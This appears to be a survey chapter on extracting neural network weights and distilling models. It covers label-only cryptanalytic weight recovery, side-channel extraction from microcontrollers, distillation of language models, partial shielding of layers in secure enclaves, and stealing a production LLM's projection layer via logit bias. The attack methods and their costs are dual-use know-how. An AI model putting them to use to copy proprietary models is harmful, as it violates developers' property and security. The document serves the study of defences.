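When *x* is below 1, the neuron outputs zero and the boundary is the horizontal line *y* = 0. Above 1, the boundary is the sloping line *y* = 2*x* − 2. The label changes at the boundary, so someone who sees only labels can trace it and find the bend at (1, 0). The bend shows that the hidden neuron switches on there, even though the network never returned the neuron's output.

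One bend isn't enough to determine the neuron's weights, because the line along which the neuron switches passes through (1, 0) but could have any tilt. In a larger network, the same neuron usually bends the boundary in several places, and two such points determine the line. With three inputs, the neuron switches along a plane, and each bend is a line within that plane. The plane could rotate around one line, but a second line fixes its position. The same reasoning applies to the thousands of inputs in a picture. Recovering the weights of neurons in deeper layers takes more than two bends, because at any given bend some neurons in the previous layer are inactive, which hides the weights attached to them.

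The bends determine a neuron's weights only up to a common multiple. If the multiple is positive, the next layer can compensate for it. A negative multiple would make the copied neuron active exactly where the original is inactive, so the copier also has to find the right sign.

Recovering weights is easier from logits than from labels, because the slope of a logit changes wherever any neuron switches on or off. With labels alone, a copier can detect a switch only where it falls on a boundary between two labels.

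### The first recovery from labels

Chen, Dong and colleagues presented the first attack of this kind at the 2024 Asiacrypt conference, in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*. They point out that four earlier papers on recovering networks from logits, including one by Jagielski and colleagues, had described label-only output as a defence. Their attack aims to reproduce the original network's scores multiplied by an unknown positive constant, a scaling that never changes a label.

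The largest network they copied had 100,489 parameters but only four hidden neurons, each connected to 25,120 inputs. All the networks chose between two classes and had fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives every output of the previous layer. For networks with random, untrained weights, the copies matched the original's label on 99.98% to 100% of a million random inputs. Random inputs are difficult for learned copies, as Jagielski and colleagues' retrained clothing classifiers showed, but a copy with the right weights doesn't need training on similar inputs.

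Chen and colleagues also copied ten trained networks, each with two hidden neurons, that told apart pairs of digits or pairs of objects, such as birds and cats. At the finer of two precision settings, the largest error in any recovered weight was about 0.0001. The networks' accuracy was poor by modern standards, ranging from 68.7% on deer versus dogs to 95.0% on eights versus nines.

The computing cost explains the small number of neurons. The copier doesn't know which neurons are active at each point on the boundary, so the attack tries many combinations of points. For *n* hidden neurons in *k* layers, the number of steps is roughly:

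n × 2^(n² + n + k)

Four neurons in one layer need about 8 million steps. Ten would need about 10³⁴, far beyond any computer.

### A network with 832 hidden neurons

At Eurocrypt 2025, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues presented a much faster method, described in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024). They claim that the number of queries and the computing time grow only polynomially with the size of the network, so doubling the number of neurons would multiply each by a roughly fixed factor instead of squaring it or worse.

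The first improvement is a test of whether two bends come from the same neuron. If they do, they fit on a common plane (or its equivalent in more dimensions), which bends from different neurons almost never do. The copier can therefore sort the bends by neuron instead of trying every combination.

The second improvement finds the signs. On the active side of a bend, the neuron's output changes as the input moves, which makes the values in later layers change faster. Later neurons therefore tend to switch sooner, and the next bend tends to be closer than on the inactive side. This is only a tendency, so the copier compares distances at many bends and takes a majority vote. If the correct side wins a share *p* of the comparisons, the number of comparisons *N* needed to keep the chance of error below α is:

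N ≥ ln(1/α) / (2(p − ½)²)

If each comparison picks a neuron's correct side 65% of the time, reducing the chance of error to 1% takes 103 comparisons. At 55%, it takes 922. In the test network, values in later layers changed faster on the active side at 96% of bends for an average neuron in the second layer and 82% for one in the third. For the most difficult neuron, they did so at 59% of bends.

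That network was a fully connected CIFAR-10 image classifier with four hidden layers and 935,370 parameters. Its accuracy was 52%, typical of this simple design but far below the 95% of the ResNet-18 networks in the enclave benchmarks. Carlini and colleagues recovered most weights to at least 18 bits of precision, an error of about one part in 260,000, and found the correct sign for all 832 hidden neurons. On a 256-core machine, recovering the weights took about 16 hours and recovering the signs took about 8.5 hours.

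Those times don't describe a complete attack by someone who has only labels. The researchers made several simplifications:

- They left out the time needed to sort the bends by neuron. Comparing about a million bends with one another would take weeks without further optimisation.
- They calculated the direction of the boundary from the network itself, whereas a copier would have to estimate it from labels.
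- They gave the attack on each layer a perfect copy of all earlier layers.
- They started the sign test from bends and boundary directions that they already knew.

The experiment is good evidence that each part of the method works on a network of this size. It is weaker evidence that the parts would work together, because small errors in one layer affect the copier's calculations for the next. Carlini and colleagues leave an optimised end-to-end attack to future work. They report the precision of the weights but not how often a finished copy gives the same label as the original.

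The method also can't find a neuron that never bends the decision boundary. Ignoring such a neuron does no harm if it is always inactive, but can make the copy inaccurate if it is always active, because it still affects the network's outputs.

### Neurons that almost never switch off

In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (October 2025), Ito, Miura and Todo challenged the polynomial-time claim, pointing to always-active neurons. They trained 20-layer networks with 256 neurons in each hidden layer, averaging 94.7% accuracy on handwritten digits and 84.8% on clothing pictures. For each layer, they fed in random noise and looked for the neurons least likely to change state. These neurons' probability of changing state fell roughly exponentially with depth.

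They then collected a million bends and counted how many each neuron had caused. The count was closely proportional to the chance that two random inputs find the neuron in different states. If the neuron is active with probability *p*, that chance is:

2p(1 − p)

A neuron that is active for half of all inputs has a value of 0.5. One that switches off for only one input in a million has a value of about 0.000002, so the copier would have to examine about 250,000 times as many bends to find as many from this neuron. If the rarest switches become exponentially rarer with each layer, the work grows exponentially with depth.

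Leaving out even one always-active neuron causes lasting errors. In another experiment, Ito and colleagues omitted one such neuron from the ninth layer and tried to recover the weights of neurons in the tenth. The error fell at first as they used more bends, then levelled off. It was smaller in wider networks, but a copier can't change the width of the original.

The two papers' experiments are compatible. In Carlini and colleagues' four-hidden-layer network, the early layers needed a few thousand bends, while later ones could need millions. Their attack's polynomial scaling depends on every important neuron switching reasonably often, and Ito and colleagues show that this becomes less likely as networks get deeper. This growth with depth would matter less for a shielded block of two or three layers than for a 20-layer network, although neither paper tested such a block.

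Ito and colleagues also propose a way to handle neurons that are always active. The ReLU has no effect on such a neuron, so its contribution merges into the next layer's weighted sums. For example, if a neuron always outputs 2*x* + 3 and a neuron in the next layer multiplies this by 4, the contribution is 8*x* + 12. The copier can learn this combined contribution from bends caused by the next layer, without knowing how it divides between the two neurons. In tests on digit classifiers with up to 13 always-active neurons in the fourth layer, the researchers could tell how many there were and recovered their combined weights almost perfectly.

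The resulting copy gives the same answers as long as these neurons stay active and the always-inactive ones stay inactive. If *n* neurons of the first kind and *m* of the second each change state with probability at most ε, the copy is correct with probability at least:

1 − (n + m)ε

With 100 such neurons and a probability of one in a million, agreement is at least 99.99%. But the probability depends on the inputs. A neuron that is always active for random noise may switch off for some photographs, so near-perfect agreement on noise doesn't guarantee near-perfect agreement on photographs.

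The paper calls both its own attack and the one by Carlini and colleagues "entirely theoretical" because both assume that the copier can locate bends without numerical error. It leaves open whether either attack would work reliably with the rounding errors of a real system.

### Measuring the device as well

A copier who holds the device may be able to learn more than the labels. In *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024) combined weight recovery with a side channel, the electromagnetic emissions of a microcontroller (a small processor for embedded devices) as it ran a network and returned only labels.

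The measurements target the ReLU operation, whose result depends on whether a neuron is active. They let the copier look for inputs at which a given neuron switches, even far from any boundary between labels. The copier can then split the network into linear parts and recover them one at a time. This avoids the main difficulty of label-only recovery and makes the attack less sensitive to neurons that rarely switch.

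The copier needs physical access to the device and knowledge of the network's layout, but not the training data or an identical device with known weights to practise on. The copier can use random inputs instead of suitable pictures.

Coqueret and colleagues report 93.2% fidelity for a fully connected network with more than 1.7 million parameters, and 88.4% for a shortened MobileNetv1, a compact image network with convolutional and pooling layers. Adversarial examples crafted on the copies fooled the original networks 95.8% and 96.7% of the time, respectively, almost as often as examples crafted on the originals would.

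The method aims to recover the weights themselves, but these copies disagreed with the originals on 6.8% and 11.6% of inputs. Learned surrogates sometimes do better, as Xiao and colleagues' best one did with full probabilities and a very large number of queries. Coqueret and colleagues prefer weight recovery because training can settle on many different solutions. This does limit learned copies, but their own results show that recovering weights from a working device also introduces errors.

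The experiment challenges the assumption that only labels leave an enclave. An enclave protects memory, but it doesn't stop the chip from giving off heat and electromagnetic radiation. The owner of a phone can open it and put a probe next to the processor, which a customer of an online service can't do to the server. Both Schlögl and Böhme, and Zhang and colleagues, exclude side channels from their analyses, so a scheme that matches whole-model shielding by their measures may still be open to this kind of attack.

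The researchers tested a microcontroller rather than an enclave, so their experiment doesn't show that a phone's enclave would leak as much. A microcontroller is much simpler than a phone or laptop processor, which runs many other operations at the same time. The researchers also examined a constant-time ReLU, which takes equally long for every input, so an attacker can't learn anything from its running time, but the emissions remain a problem.

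Physical attacks can exploit memory faults as well as emissions. Coqueret and colleagues describe an earlier attack that caused such faults to recover some of a network's weight bits, then trained a copy to fill in the rest. The attack worked on networks as large as ResNet-34, but the copier needed some real data from the task.

### How the conditions differ from distillation

Weight recovery and distillation can both work from labels alone, but they have very different requirements. The table compares Carlini and colleagues' weight-recovery method with label-only distillation of image classifiers.

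| Condition | Weight recovery | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Type of network | Fully connected layers with ReLU | Any classifier |
| Layout of the layers | Known exactly | Helpful but not essential |
| Inputs | Any numbers the copier chooses, including ones that match no picture | Real or generated pictures, preferably similar to the task |
| Numerical precision | Very high | Ordinary |
| Main obstacle | Rounding errors and neurons that rarely switch | Too few informative labels and imperfect training |

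To recover the weights accurately, the copier has to locate the boundary between labels very precisely. Chen and colleagues tested this on a network with 2,048 inputs and four hidden neurons. When they located the boundary to within 10⁻¹², the largest error in a weight was about 0.0007, and the copy gave a different label on 0.02% of random inputs. At 10⁻¹⁴, the largest error fell to about 0.000005, and the labels matched on all one million inputs.

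An ordinary photograph doesn't allow such small changes. If its colour values run from 0 to 1 in 256 levels, the smallest possible change is about 0.004. An app that accepts only standard image files would block the attack in this form, but someone could still distil the network from photographs. The network's arithmetic also limits the attack, because many networks use 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits, while the label-only experiments used 64-bit numbers, which hold about sixteen.

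When only the last layers are in the enclave, the device's owner can choose its inputs more freely, because the feature values needn't come from a photograph and can change in much smaller steps. Weight recovery also works best on a short block of fully connected ReLU layers. A single linear layer is simpler still, because it has no hidden neurons to find.

The three private layers of eNNclave's indoor-scene network are a possible target, but they hold more than five times as many weights as Carlini and colleagues' network, and none of these experiments attacked a block inside an enclave. The developer could have the enclave round incoming feature values, which would make the bends harder to find. Rounding would do little against distillation, because a copier training on ordinary pictures doesn't need to find the bends.

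## Language models copied from their text with and without token probabilities

The weight-recovery attacks work on ReLU networks whose inputs can change by tiny amounts. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) points out that language models are built differently. Their inputs are tokens (words or pieces of words), which a copier can't change by tiny amounts, and they contain attention layers and activation functions that these attacks can't handle. A copier who sees only a language model's text therefore has to rely mainly on distillation.

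### A label for every token

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, turns the logits into probabilities and emits one token, which becomes part of the input for the next step. The soft output is the full set of scores, and the hard label is the emitted token. The BART tests in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark had only two possible labels, whereas Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. At each step, its soft output therefore contains about 128,000 scores, while the hard label carries at most about 17 bits (log₂ 128,000).

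Most tokens carry much less information, because the earlier text makes them predictable. But one query that returns 500 tokens gives the copier 500 training examples, each with a different context, whereas an image classifier returns one label per picture.

How much the copier can learn also depends on how the system picks each token. Suppose that after "The cat sat on the", a model gives "mat" 60%, "sofa" 25%, "floor" 10% and all other tokens 5% between them. With argmax decoding, the system always emits the most likely token, "mat", so repeating the query reveals nothing new. With sampling, it picks at random according to the probabilities. In 1,000 samples, "mat" would appear about 600 times, and the copier's estimate of its probability would typically be off by about 1.5 percentage points. Halving that error takes four times as many samples. Sampling reveals unlikely tokens much more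 slowly, since a token with a probability of one in 100,000 would appear on average only once in 100,000 samples.

Sampling also changes what the surrogate learns. If the protected network samples token *y* from its probabilities *p*, the surrogate's average hard-label loss is:

E[−log q_y] = −Σₖ pₖ log qₖ = H(p, q)

On average, the loss on sampled text equals the cross-entropy that a copier would use with soft outputs, so sampled text trains the surrogate towards the original's probabilities, though with random noise. Argmax text trains it to put 100% probability on the most likely token. Many systems sample at a lower temperature or exclude unlikely tokens, and the surrogate then learns the altered probabilities.

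Fidelity is harder to define for text than for images. If a surrogate picked the same token as the original 99% of the time, and its errors were independent, only 37% of its 100-token responses would match the original's word for word. Two responses with different wording can still reach the same conclusion, so researchers often compare only the final answers.

### Students that improve without agreeing closely

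Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, measured accuracy and agreement using Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights and Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion. Of the 19 tasks, six covered mathematics, eight covered common sense and five covered following instructions.

For mathematics and common sense, agreement is the percentage of questions on which student and teacher give the same final answer. The table shows agreement for students trained on the dataset's own answers and for distilled students.

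| Teacher and student | Task | Dataset's answers | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B, Qwen-0.5B | AddSub (addition and subtraction) | 71.39 | 81.77 |
| | MultiArith (arithmetic in several steps) | 73.67 | 84.67 |
| | ARC-easy (school science) | 66.45 | 70.74 |
| | ARC-challenge (harder school science) | 50.94 | 54.35 |
| Llama-8B, Llama-1B | MultiArith | 62.5 | 71.5 |
| | GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 12.66 | 14.02 |

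As with image classifiers, much of the agreement comes from both models being right. On MultiArith, Qwen-14B was 96.2% accurate and its distilled 0.5B students were 86% to 91% accurate, depending on the method. Each student therefore had to agree with the teacher on at least 82% of the questions, close to the measured agreement of 84.67%. On GSM8K, the distilled Qwen-0.5B agreed with the same teacher only 34.95% of the time, mainly because the student got most of the problems wrong.

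Ramesh and colleagues found no reliable link between a student's agreement with its teacher and its performance on most tasks, and a clearly negative one on MultiArith (a rank correlation of −0.63). They conclude that effective students often depart from their teachers. But elsewhere in the paper, "performance" in the same kind of table means improvement from distillation. If it means that here too, the negative correlation could arise because small students improve most but agree least with their teachers.

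The researchers also compared the students' written reasoning with the teacher's, using BLEU, a score for overlapping words and phrases. Distillation from Qwen-14B raised Qwen-0.5B's BLEU score on GSM8K from 47.31 to 51.39. BLEU can be high even when the answer is wrong. In one example, a student followed the teacher's steps but calculated 28 × 4 as 56 instead of 112. In another, the student reached the right answer by completely different steps.

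### How much the probabilities helped

The same study compares three distillation methods. SeqKD, as the paper defines it, trains the student only on text the teacher generates. RevKD uses the teacher's probabilities and penalises the student for favouring tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability. GKD also uses the teacher's probabilities, but half its training text comes from the student, so the teacher has to score text it didn't generate.

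The table gives average accuracy on the six mathematics tasks in per cent. Each student trained on about 10,000 problems.

| Teacher | Student | Dataset's answers | Teacher's text (SeqKD) | Teacher's probabilities (RevKD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | Qwen-0.5B | 52.84 | 56.90 | 63.21 |
| Qwen-14B | Qwen-1.5B | 67.53 | 69.88 | 73.77 |
| Qwen-14B | Qwen-3B | 71.47 | 73.56 | 76.53 |
| Qwen-14B | Qwen-7B | 77.81 | 77.16 | 78.02 |
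| Llama-8B | Llama-1B | 41.98 | 45.48 | 50.02 |
| Llama-8B | Llama-3B | 63.32 | 63.53 | 65.99 |

Across the study's eleven teacher-student pairs, distillation from text (SeqKD) raised accuracy by an average of 2.1 points, and RevKD, which uses token probabilities, raised it by 6.0. Hiding the probabilities therefore removed about two-thirds of the gain. Ramesh and colleagues report no significant difference between the three methods on the mathematics average, but their test doesn't compare methods within each pair, and RevKD beat SeqKD in all eleven.

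The results for common sense were less consistent. GKD beat SeqKD in ten of the eleven pairs, but RevKD did so in only seven. Some of the failures look like faulty training rather than a lack of information. One RevKD student scored 16.72% on HellaSwag, where guessing among the four endings would give 25%. For following instructions, both methods that used probabilities improved significantly on training with the dataset's answers, but SeqKD did not.

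SeqKD may not have used only text. In separate tests, the researchers changed the temperature of the teacher's probabilities, and the scores before the change match the SeqKD results almost exactly. Increasing the temperature to 2 raised one student's mathematics score from 65.09% to 66.93%. Text sampled at that temperature is usually much worse, so the improvement suggests that the student was also trained on the probabilities. If so, a student trained only on text might have scored lower than the table shows.

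The paper reports agreement for all distilled students together, so it doesn't establish whether students trained on text agreed with their teachers less often than those trained on probabilities. It does establish that the students trained on text were usually less accurate.

Work on reasoning models also measures the student's performance rather than its agreement with the teacher. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that students trained on summaries of a model's reasoning, and then with reinforcement learning, performed about as well as students that had the full reasoning. Shortening the reasoning text may therefore not protect developers from competition. The result doesn't show that the students copied the teacher faithfully, because reinforcement learning rewards a student for succeeding at the task, even where the teacher fails.

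### Hiding early or late layers

A copier may also have most of a language model's weights. In *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, the copier knew the layout of the layers held in secure hardware, replaced them with randomly initialized layers and trained the resulting model on answers to 51,000 prompts. Half the prompts came from Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and half from training questions for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

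The study measures the copy by its distillation ratio, the copy's score on a benchmark divided by the original's. The table gives the average ratio over 16 benchmarks as a percentage.

| Hidden layers | Llama2-70B | Llama2-7B | Mistral-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 77.9 | 86.5 | 73.7 | 88.9 |
| First one or two layers | 21.9 | 25.3 | 22.5 | 23.9 |
| All layers | 22.8 | 25.9 | 22.8 | 22.4 |

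The settings in the first two rows don't always hide the same number of layers, but a separate test on Llama2-70B hid two layers each time. Hiding the last two gave a ratio of 74.9%, and hiding the first two gave 21.7%. For these models, hiding early layers worked far better than hiding late ones.

A ratio of 22% means complete failure, because guessing earns some marks on the multiple-choice benchmarks and raises the average. With the first two layers hidden, the Llama2-70B copy scored 25.6% on four-option science questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and almost zero on mathematics problems that required a written answer.

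More prompts helped only when the last layer was hidden. For Llama2-7B, increasing the number of prompts from 51,000 to 500,000 raised the ratio from 86.5% to 96.9% with the last layer hidden, but only from 25.3% to 25.8% with the first layer hidden.

The researchers also moved the hidden block through each model and found that the positions giving strong protection differed between models. In Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers, hiding any single layer before about the fourteenth kept the ratio near 20%, while hiding later layers gave less protection. In Mistral-7B, protection weakened at about the 24th layer. In Phi-2 and Phi-1.5, only the first pair of layers gave strong protection, and in the much smaller OPT-350M, the middle layers protected best.

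Hiding a small part of the first layer of Llama2-7B left the ratio at about 85%, but hiding the whole layer brought it to 22%. Hiding more had little further effect on the copier, but it made the model harder for an honest customer to adapt. Accuracy on a mathematics task fell from 29% to 21% as the hidden block grew from one layer to five.

### Random starting weights

These results depend heavily on the copier's starting weights. When every layer was hidden, the copier had to train the whole language model from random weights on 51,000 answers, which is far too few. A real copier would start from another public model. The study therefore shows that hiding early layers limits the copier to what a very weak attack achieves against a fully hidden model. Poor surrogates similarly made whole-model shielding look stronger than it was in the 2024 image benchmark.

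Starting from public weights might also undo the advantage of hiding early layers, as it may have done when Serdab hid the first layers of image networks. The study's method for choosing how many layers to hide doesn't account for a copier with better starting weights either. It measures how badly the model performs with random weights in the hidden layers, before any training. This predicted the copy's quality very well in Llama2-7B (a correlation of −0.98) but poorly in OPT-350M (−0.33).

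The paper supports its preference for early layers with a theorem about an infinitely deep, simplified transformer, but the experiments are much better evidence. In the theorem, each layer doubles the part of the values that all tokens have in common and multiplies the differences between tokens by less than 2. If the differences grew by a factor of 1.5 per layer, their size relative to the common part would fall to 0.3% of its starting value after 20 layers. Random weights in an early layer introduce a common part that later layers amplify until the model can no longer tell the tokens apart. But the same equations imply that the original model would also fail to tell tokens apart on almost any input, since its tokens nearly always have a common part already.

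### Answers or internal values

The study also indirectly compares hard and soft information. The hidden block passes its output to layers that the copier controls, so the copier can read those values. When the last decoder layer of Llama2-70B was hidden, a replacement trained on the model's answers reached a ratio of 78.1%, and one trained to reproduce the hidden layer's output values reached 77.4%. The richer information gave no advantage in task scores, but the two attacks used different training settings, so better tuning might reveal one.

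The ratio of a copy's benchmark score to the original's doesn't measure fidelity. The Llama2-7B copy with a hidden last layer scored 110% of the original's result on MMLU, probably because half its training prompts resembled that test. To score higher, it must have answered some questions differently from the original.

Even with logits, rebuilding hidden or altered weights can take a lot of compute. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) estimates that reversing its protection takes about 50 times as much compute as fine-tuning the model once. On a small Qwen model, the copy's perplexity was still falling at the largest budget, and recovery worked better with text similar to what the developer had used. Perplexity measures how well the copy predicts text, so these results don't show how faithfully it reproduces the original model.

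The device's owner may have an easier way to copy the model. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, attacked a scheme in which the GPU holds shuffled weights and the enclave masks the values it sends out. TEESlice uses each mask once, but this scheme saves time by mixing every mask from a small fixed set. The resulting pattern let the researchers recover the secrets of one layer of an eight-billion-weight Llama 3 model in about six minutes. Their attack used the traffic between the enclave and the GPU, so returning only text to the user wouldn't have prevented it.

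### The final projection layer

In 2024, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed that logits can reveal a language model's last layer without any distillation. This layer, the projection, multiplies a vector of *h* hidden values by a matrix *W* to get one logit for each token in the vocabulary:

z = W · g(x)

Here g(x) is the vector that the rest of the model computes from the text *x*. A model might have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens but only 4,096 hidden values, so its logits can't vary freely. With one hidden value and three tokens, for example, every set of logits would be a multiple of the same three numbers, such as 1, 2 and −1. With *h* hidden values, every set is a weighted sum of *h* such patterns. After collecting slightly more than *h* sets, the copier can count the patterns to find *h* and calculate the matrix.

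The copier recovers *W* only up to multiplication by an unknown *h* × *h* matrix, because the earlier layers could apply such a matrix to the hidden values and the projection could undo it, leaving every logit unchanged. The method does not reveal the rest of the model, and the researchers saw no obvious way to extend it to a second layer.

The researchers used the attack to recover the projections of two older commercial OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for about $4 and $12 in queries. After alignment, the typical error in a weight was less than 0.001, compared with 0.02 for random weights. They confirmed the hidden size of GPT-3.5 Turbo with OpenAI but didn't extract its projection. They estimated that doing so would cost between $2,000 and $8,000, depending on the version.

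OpenAI's service returned only the probabilities of the top five tokens, but it let customers raise or lower the score of any token through a feature called logit bias. Carlini and colleagues could work out all the logits by raising different tokens into the top five. They report that OpenAI and Google have since changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive.

Later work combined this approach with distillation. *Clone What You Can't Steal* (2025) recovered a projection from fewer than 10,000 queries that returned the top logits, then trained a smaller model to replace the remaining layers. It reports that a six-layer student's perplexity was 7.31% higher than the teacher's and that the attack took under 24 hours of GPU time. It also reports a 97.6% match in the geometry of the hidden values, which is different from the share of tokens on which the two models agree.

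### What text-only access removes

Hiding the probabilities doesn't stop the projection attack if the copier can still use logit bias. The copier can raise a token's score until the model emits it, then use the amount needed to work out how far its logit was below the top token's. In tests, the best version of this attack recovered each logit to 18 bits of precision with 3.7 queries on average. When the top five probabilities were available, the attack needed a quarter of a query per logit and reached 23 bits. All the attacks in the paper needed logit bias, so removing it as well would block them.

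Without either feature, the copier could only estimate probabilities by sampling repeatedly. The projection attack needs accurate logits for more than *h* tokens in about as many contexts, and most of those tokens would be too unlikely to appear in any reasonable number of samples.

The same counting argument as for a small classifier shows how much information the copier loses. With 128,000 tokens and 4,096 hidden values, the projection has about 524 million weights. About 4,096 full sets of logits would be enough to recover it, up to the unknown scrambling. If the copier already knew the hidden values, recovering each weight to 8 bits from emitted tokens would take at least:

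524 million × 8 / 17 ≈ 247 million tokens

If each token carried only 3 bits, it would take about 1.4 billion tokens, or 2.8 million answers of 500 tokens each. As with image classifiers, a useful copy needs far fewer answers. For Llama2-7B with its last layer hidden, 500,000 were enough.
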